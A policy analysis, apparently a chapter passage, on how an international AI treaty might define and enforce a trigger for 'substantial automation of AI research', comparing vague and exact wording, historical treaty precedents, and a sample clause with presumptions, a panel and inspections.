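Critics also object that the line comes too late and that a rival could not easily see it from outside. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled while people were still involved in the work, which supports the first objection. A state waiting for full autonomy would have had no reason to act on this large acceleration.

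Supporters can reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. A state that fears sabotage does not know when its rival will act, so it has a reason to stop well short of provoking it. The rival can also start with a warning or a minor cyberattack, which limits the damage if it has misjudged. This argument supports threats better than treaties, because a state that plans sabotage makes its own judgement, while a state that invokes a treaty trigger has to persuade the other party that a duty has begun. Even for threats, the argument holds only if the threatened state can tell roughly which activities risk sabotage. A laboratory that automates a little more each month, and hears no objection, may conclude that it is safe.

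### How long the readings stay apart

A dispute over a vague trigger could end without anybody settling it, because the laboratory may eventually satisfy even the most demanding reading. Suppose one government thinks automation is substantial once it speeds up AI progress 1.5 times, and the other thinks the speed-up must be 4 times. If the speed-up doubles every T months, the two readings give different answers for

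T × log₂(4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.42 × T months.

That is 17 months if the speed-up doubles every year, but less than six if it doubles every four months.

A short gap is less reassuring than it may sound, because a laboratory makes more progress during a delay when the speed-up grows faster. The last column below shows how much progress, measured at the pace before automation, a laboratory would make during a year-long dispute that starts at a speed-up of 1.5.

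| Speed-up doubles every | Readings differ for | Progress during a one-year dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 34 months | 22 months' worth |
| 12 months | 17 months | 26 months' worth |
| 6 months | 8.5 months | 39 months' worth |
| 4 months | 5.7 months | 61 months' worth |

In the last row, the laboratory would make five years' progress during the legal dispute, and its speed-up would reach 12 by the end.

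Real disputes often take longer than a year. The patent complaint against Argentina took about two years to settle, and the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six. Even with a willing host, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic before it could estimate the company's pace. That is nearly half of the 5.7 months. Of the procedures discussed so far, only the Iranian snapback, with its 30-day limit, would fit comfortably within the fastest case.

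All these figures assume steady doubling, which nobody has shown for research automation. The published estimates for Anthropic came from different methods and had wide margins of error, so they cannot give a doubling time. If computing power becomes the limit, the speed-up might level off at 3. The stricter government's reading would then never be met, and the dispute could last as long as the treaty. If automation instead speeds up further automation, each doubling may take less time than the last, and the window would be shorter than the table shows.

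### When an exact line does worse

Exact limits also fail. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought people were entitled to go deliberately right up to a legal limit without crossing it. A laboratory facing a limit of 50 per cent could stay at 49 per cent indefinitely. Governments can also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the US government arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily".

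Technology can make exact wording obsolete as well. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that general wording can survive such changes, while vague wording invites conflicting interpretations. He tested this with 450 law students and legal professionals, who competed for prizes by writing advice on an invented treaty that limited certain satellites. He varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the satellite was, and whether the client was a government with a strong interest in a lenient answer. General wording tended to make the advice more consistent, even when the client wanted leniency. Some participants relied on the text, while others warned that a lenient reading would make the client look non-compliant. But the participants had only a prize at stake, and a government lawyer whose country's leading AI company faces inspection might be more willing to defend a lenient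 reading.

Canfil contrasts the Geneva Protocol of 1925 with the much longer Chemical Weapons Convention. The Protocol, at about 350 words, covered new chemical weapons for decades, while the Convention's parties had to amend its lists after Novichok was invented. The contrast is a little unfair to the Convention, because its general ban already covered Novichok and only the lists were out of date. But Canfil's distinction between general and vague wording is useful for AI. "Automation by any technique" is general and should still apply as technology changes, whereas "substantial" is vague, and new technology will not make it clearer.

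The best argument for vagueness is that a cautious state may stay further from a limit if it doesn't know exactly where the limit is. Whether this works depends on what the state expects to happen if it goes too far. In an invented example, a laboratory can automate up to 60 per cent of its research this year. It gains 1 for each percentage point it automates and would lose 50 if inspected. Under an exact trigger, inspections begin above 50 per cent. Under a vague one, the laboratory thinks the decider is equally likely to set the limit anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent.

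If the decider is certain to act, the laboratory stops at 50 under the exact trigger. Under the vague trigger, each point above 40 gains the laboratory 1 but adds a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 2.5. The laboratory therefore stops at 40, ten points earlier than under the exact trigger.

Now suppose the chance that anybody will act is only one in four, which lowers the laboratory's expected loss from inspections to 12.5. The exact line still holds, because crossing it would gain the laboratory at most 10. Under the vague trigger, each extra point adds about 0.6 to the expected loss and gains the laboratory 1, so it goes all the way to 60. In this example, the exact line works if the expected loss is above 10, but the vague trigger works only if it is above 20.

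A vague trigger should therefore make people more cautious when somebody is likely to apply it, the consequences are severe and the gain from going a little further is small. Tax authorities and domestic courts can often create these conditions. Two governments racing to build AI are much less able to. Each extra step in automation may be very valuable to them, and a government that applies the trigger to its own laboratories need not worry about crossing the line by mistake, since it can decide where the line is.

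## Clauses that keep the wording open and the obligation firm

In the last example, the laboratory was more careful under a vague limit only when somebody was likely to apply it. Drafters can make that more likely by keeping the phrase "substantial automation of AI research" and being exact about the rest of the clause, such as who has to prove what, which duty comes first and who decides. Each addition removes some of the freedom that allowed both sides to sign and so makes agreement harder, though some additions do this much less than others.

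### A list of signs

The easiest addition is probably a list of examples. A treaty could state that the signs of substantial automation include AI systems writing most of a laboratory's code or leading most of its research tasks, and that other signs may also qualify. Governments would then argue first about code and tasks, which they can at least count. Because the list is open, a laboratory could not escape the obligation by automating in a way nobody had foreseen.

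Negotiators will still argue over the entries, since each delegation wants signs that its rival will show first. A country whose laboratories rely heavily on coding agents would try to leave code out. The entries also become outdated, because once AI writes most of the code everywhere, that sign no longer distinguishes one laboratory from another.

The UN General Assembly did something similar with the word "aggression" in 1974, after more than twenty years of intermittent work. Its definition lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and leaves the Security Council free to add others. It also treats the first use of armed force as prima facie evidence of aggression, which the Council may set aside in light of the circumstances. The drafting is sensible, but a list like this does little unless the body applying it is willing to decide, and the Council has called very few acts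 aggression since 1974.

### A number that a party may rebut

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places heavier duties on developers of AI models with "high-impact capabilities", a vague term, but presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users.

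A presumption of this kind addresses the case of a laboratory that stays at 49 per cent forever, because the other side can still try to prove its case below the line. Above the line, the burden rightly moves to the state that has the records. A wrong measurement also does less harm, because the presumption can be rebutted. If estimates of a laboratory's speed-up have a standard error of 0.3 and the true figure is 1.7, about one estimate in six will come out at 2 or more by chance.

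The delegations still have to agree on a number, though this is easier when being on the wrong side of it doesn't settle the whole argument. A less obvious drawback is that rebutting the presumption means opening the laboratory's records. Anthropic kept such evidence out of METR's public review, and a government might rather lose the argument than show it to a rival. The European system also depends on the Commission's authority over the companies. Without a similar authority over the states, they would announce opposite conclusions about whether the presumption had been rebutted.

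### Small duties first

If a trigger activates every duty at once, borderline cases are worth disputing. Suppose the full set of inspections places a burden of 10 on the host state and a serious dispute places a burden of 3. The host gains from disputing any finding it has more than a 30 per cent chance of overturning. If the treaty instead divides the duties into four steps with a burden of 2.5 each, disputing one step is a greater burden than accepting it, even for a host that is certain to win. Real governments look further ahead than this and will resist the first step if they think it makes the others inevitable. Smaller steps should still help in cases like January 2020, when some of the World Health Organization's advisers hesitated over the coronavirus because their choice was all or nothing.

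The least demanding obligation would be a duty to consult, which almost any government will accept. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two countries should start with regular exchanges about risk and set red lines later, if at all, once there is a minimum of trust. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the talks the two militaries have held about safety at sea since 1998. They think such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

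China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI treaty should therefore state that disputes over other subjects do not suspend the duty to consult. A government could still stay away, but it would be in plain breach, and its rival could say so without arguing about the meaning of "substantial". Consultations under the treaty also need an end date after which either side can move to the next step. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the next step will prolong the talks to avoid it.

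### A decider whom one party cannot block

Drafters have since learned to prevent the unfilled seats that blocked the disputes commissions under the postwar peace treaties. Under World Trade Organization rules, if the parties to a dispute cannot agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. The organization's members then adopt the panel's report unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

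The treaty must also set a default for when the decider cannot reach a decision, and that default may matter more than who the decider is. If the default is no inspection, the host can avoid one by prolonging the deadlock, while a default of inspection lets the accuser force one the same way, much as Britain, France and Germany could restore the sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A middle course is to let inspectors in for a short visit only to take measurements, which leaves the legal question open but gives the decider better evidence.

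This remedy is the hardest to accept, because it gives outsiders some power over laboratories that both governments regard as vital. The other remedies depend on it, since a list and a presumption are of little use if each party applies them to itself.

### Words now, a number later

Any list or number will need revision, so drafters usually add a fixed date for review. Some agree only on wording at first and expect to agree on a number later. The most famous case is the United Nations climate convention of 1992, whose objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The convention gave three tests but no number: ecosystems could adapt naturally, food production was not under threat, and economic development could continue sustainably.

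| Year | Step | Years since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | "Dangerous" interference, without a number | 0 |
| 1996 | European Union ministers adopt 2°C of warming as their own reading | 4 |
| 2009 | The Copenhagen Accord recognises a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, but the conference only takes note of it | 17 |
| 2010 | The parties adopt the 2°C goal at Cancún, over Bolivia's objection, and schedule a review | 18 |
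| 2015 | The Paris Agreement aims for "well below" 2°C, and for efforts to stay within 1.5°C | 23 |

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between the first step and the last.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set exact emission limits for richer countries before the parties had agreed on a temperature goal or on what "dangerous" meant. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that states can take on firm duties before they agree on what counts as dangerous. The temperature goals are a less helpful precedent, because no state acquires a new duty if the world passes 1.5°C. That must have made the figure much easier to accept than one that would open a laboratory to inspectors.

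Even the Paris Agreement's numerical temperature goal leaves room for interpretation, because the treaty measures warming from "pre-industrial levels" without defining them or specifying how many years to average. After 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, scientists had to explain that one year did not mean the goal was lost. A figure for the pace of AI research would have the same problem with its reference period.

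Eighteen years is far too long for AI, whose role in Anthropic's research changed greatly within six months. The ozone treaties moved faster. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required governments to cooperate on research but not to reduce anything, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on the chemicals two and a half years later. A two-thirds vote of the Protocol's parties can also tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the change binds every party without another round of ratification. It helped that only a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

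An AI treaty could save time by including a provisional number that applies until the parties agree on another. The side that likes the provisional number will be in no hurry to replace it, so the delegations will argue about it almost as hard as about a permanent one. But a number will be in force while they negotiate the replacement.

### What the AI proposals do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Its plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts from computing power, as most drafters do. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those above 10²². An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and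 the parties could change the figures after it took effect. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They also want to stop before any system can automate AI research, so they would consider a trigger at "substantial automation" too late.

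A limit on computing power does not stop people from finding better algorithms, so the plan also restricts research, which it defines in words rather than numbers. Article VIII of the institute's related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers five kinds of research. One is any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models "that would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". A division with a representative from each party classifies such research as controlled or banned, answers researchers' questions about where the boundary lies, and can move the boundary as conditions change. So a proposal that relies on counting chips also uses an open term and a named decider. The decider has a great deal of power, because it can create duties that a party never accepted by modifying the categories.

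*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which a model above a compute threshold would need rigorous oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause its development if the risks were "unacceptable". The threshold only determines which models the institutes examine, rather like the schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The institutes would have to rely on tests that are still immature, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

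Their survey of other proposals also shows that even people who want the same thing struggle to agree on a number. The suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal calls for a yearly review of its threshold, while other researchers think a revision may be necessary "every couple of months".

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the opposite kind of trigger, one that would loosen the limits once AI was safe enough. The difficulty is much the same, because the conditions that best capture the risk tend to be the hardest to verify. Finke proposes putting the limits in place at once and leaving the exit condition for later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for the parties to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two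 years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken.

This is faster than the climate convention, but the default is risky. A state that wants to be free of the limits can escape them by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke reasonably requires the parties' consent so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict for them, but it would be safer to let the limits continue during a deadlock.

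Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, wants a system in which the level of response rises and falls with the risk, rather than one that begins with a red line. His proposal appeared shortly after the September summit. According to 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* ("China proposes a common language of risk to the US"), which draws on the South China Morning Post, Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. China and the US would first need terms that governments, companies and researchers all understand, so that they could judge when an AI system's autonomy becomes dangerous, which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

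The levels are a good idea for the same reasons that small duties generally are. But Liu's third question is in effect a red line, and a shared vocabulary does not answer it. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed to outsiders, and Washington would probably see that as a request for its secrets. His view is not necessarily the institute's. Li Yan, who directs the institute's research on technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* ("Why are safety red lines needed?") that a multilateral framework could cap the competition or draw red lines for it.

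Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019 and published three reports on terminology. Some of the most important terms are still ambiguous. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal that warned of a *zhineng baofa*. The phrase can mean "intelligence explosion", the runaway feedback that a trigger on research automation is meant to catch, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

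### A sample clause

The following hypothetical clause combines all these remedies. In it, "the host" is the party with the laboratory.

> 1. Automation of AI research is substantial when AI systems, by whatever technique, do so much of a laboratory's research that the other party can no longer follow its progress through yearly reports.
> 2. Signs of substantial automation include: (a) AI systems write most of the laboratory's code; (b) AI systems lead most of its research tasks; (c) its models improve much faster than before. Other signs may count.
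> 3. A party that sees any of these signs may call for consultations. They begin within 7 days, and the host shall bring its own figures on each sign.
> 4. After 21 days of consultations, either party may ask the Panel for a decision within 30 days. Each party keeps one member on the Panel. The parties choose the chair and two substitutes before this treaty enters into force. If a party's seat is empty, the others decide, and the chair breaks ties.
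> 5. The Panel shall presume that automation is substantial if the best estimate under the Annex puts the laboratory's progress over the past six months at twice its reference pace or more. The host may rebut this by showing that AI systems caused less than half of the increase.
> 6. If the Panel finds automation substantial, the host shall admit inspectors within 7 days. If the Panel does not decide in time, the host shall admit them within 7 days for a 14-day visit, only to measure the signs in paragraph 2.
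> 7. The parties shall review the Annex every six months. Its figures apply until the parties agree on others.

The procedure takes at most 65 days from the first complaint to the arrival of inspectors. In the fastest case considered earlier, where the speed-up starts at 1.5 times and doubles every four months, the laboratory would make as much progress in those 65 days as it would have made in about four months at the old pace. In a year-long dispute, it would make five years' worth.

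METR's review of Anthropic took longer than this whole procedure, so the Annex would have to require the parties to measure the pace routinely, before anybody complained. Otherwise, the Panel would have no estimate to work from.

### Three laboratories

In the first laboratory, AI systems write 80 per cent of the code, but people choose the experiments, direct them closely and judge the results, and the models improve 1.3 times as fast as before. One sign is present, so the other party can call for consultations and the host must bring its figures. The clause probably has no further effect, because the presumption does not apply and a yearly report from this laboratory covers about sixteen months of progress at the old rate, which a rival can still follow. The accuser could go to the Panel but would probably lose. It would still have learned more about the laboratory than a rival government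 can usually learn from what companies publish.

The second laboratory has doubled its pace. If the best estimate is 2.1, the presumption applies and the host has to rebut it. If AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the rebuttal fails and inspectors arrive. The clause handles this case best. The parties could not spend months arguing about how sure they had to be, because paragraph 5 refers to the best estimate, or about the comparison period, because the Annex would already contain one.

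An estimate of 1.97, like METR's, would fall just short. The accuser would then bear the burden of proof before the Panel under paragraph 1, but could well succeed if AI also led much of the research. If it failed, it could try again after the next measurement.

The third laboratory is one whose government is suspected of hiding automation. If the laboratory is known, inspectors could use several of the 28 mechanisms that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists for checking a ban on certain AI research. They could interview staff, have an AI system screen the laboratory's code, or examine what its chips are processing. They could also test its models for gains that the declared research does not explain, much as inspectors in Iraq did with missing growth medium. Financial rewards can also bring out witnesses, and an American programme for reporting securities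 fraud has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

The clause fails if the laboratory is secret. The accuser sees no code or tasks and cannot test an unreleased model. The Panel has nothing to apply the presumption to, and inspectors admitted by default still need to know which site to inspect. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A large secret programme is easier to find than a small one, because testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips, as would running thousands of research agents. But automation also leaves fewer people in the programme who could report it.

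Drafters can reduce this problem a little by adjusting the standard of proof. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, and Britain could not prove directly who had laid them or who had known about them. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that when one state has exclusive control of the territory, the other may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. A treaty paragraph with a similar rule could let the Panel count a refusal of access against the host. The Panel would still need a suspicion about a particular place, and if it inferred too readily, it would raise more false alarms.

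Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the US and China can notify each other of AI incidents, each needs a system that requires its own companies to report them. Paragraph 3 depends on the same kind of system, because a government cannot bring figures that its companies have not given it.

### Fighting over the decider instead

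The main objection to this approach is that rivals may fight as hard over who decides as they would have over the number, and perhaps harder, because a government can calculate how a number will affect it but has to guess what a panel will do. Public statements from both sides in 2026 give the objection some support. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster insisted that the line between genuine security threats and mere competition "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. Drawing the line jointly would give each government a veto. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, has proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow down, but agreeing on a definition would not settle who applies it. Bessent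 made no commitment to limit the technology in his November speech, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* ("Bessent: have no illusions about US-China AI regulation").

Parties can also continue the fight after signing a treaty. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. The following September, a panel ruled for China in a dispute over American tariffs. The United States appealed to the body, which could not hear the case, so the ruling has had no legal effect.

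One reply is that if the treaty names nobody to decide, the host decides for its own laboratory, as Washington has in practice decided what its promise on arms sales to Taiwan means. A government that expects to be the accuser should therefore prefer almost any panel to none. This argument will not persuade a government that expects to be the host, and at present the United States has more to lose from inspections because its laboratories are ahead. It might still prefer a panel if it feared a secret Chinese programme more than it valued its own privacy.

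The parties can also answer this objection by limiting the decider's powers, so that it matters less who decides. A panel that can only order a two-week visit to take measurements is easier to accept than one that can halt a training run. The sample clause therefore includes no power to stop research. Drafters who wanted a pause would have to reserve it for a later step with a stricter procedure, and the objection would apply in full to that step.

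Bitter enemies have also accepted outside deciders. In January 1981, to end the hostage crisis, Iran and the United States agreed to send thousands of financial claims to a tribunal of nine, with three members from each country and three from elsewhere. It has since dealt with more than 3,900 cases. But those claims concerned money and mostly past events. Successful American claimants could also collect from a fund of Iranian assets in a Dutch bank, which Iran had agreed to top up, so the tribunal did not have to rely on the loser's cooperation each time. The nearest equivalent to that fund for AI might be sealed records that laboratories deposit every month and that the Panel could open in a dispute. Neither government appears to have offered anything like this.
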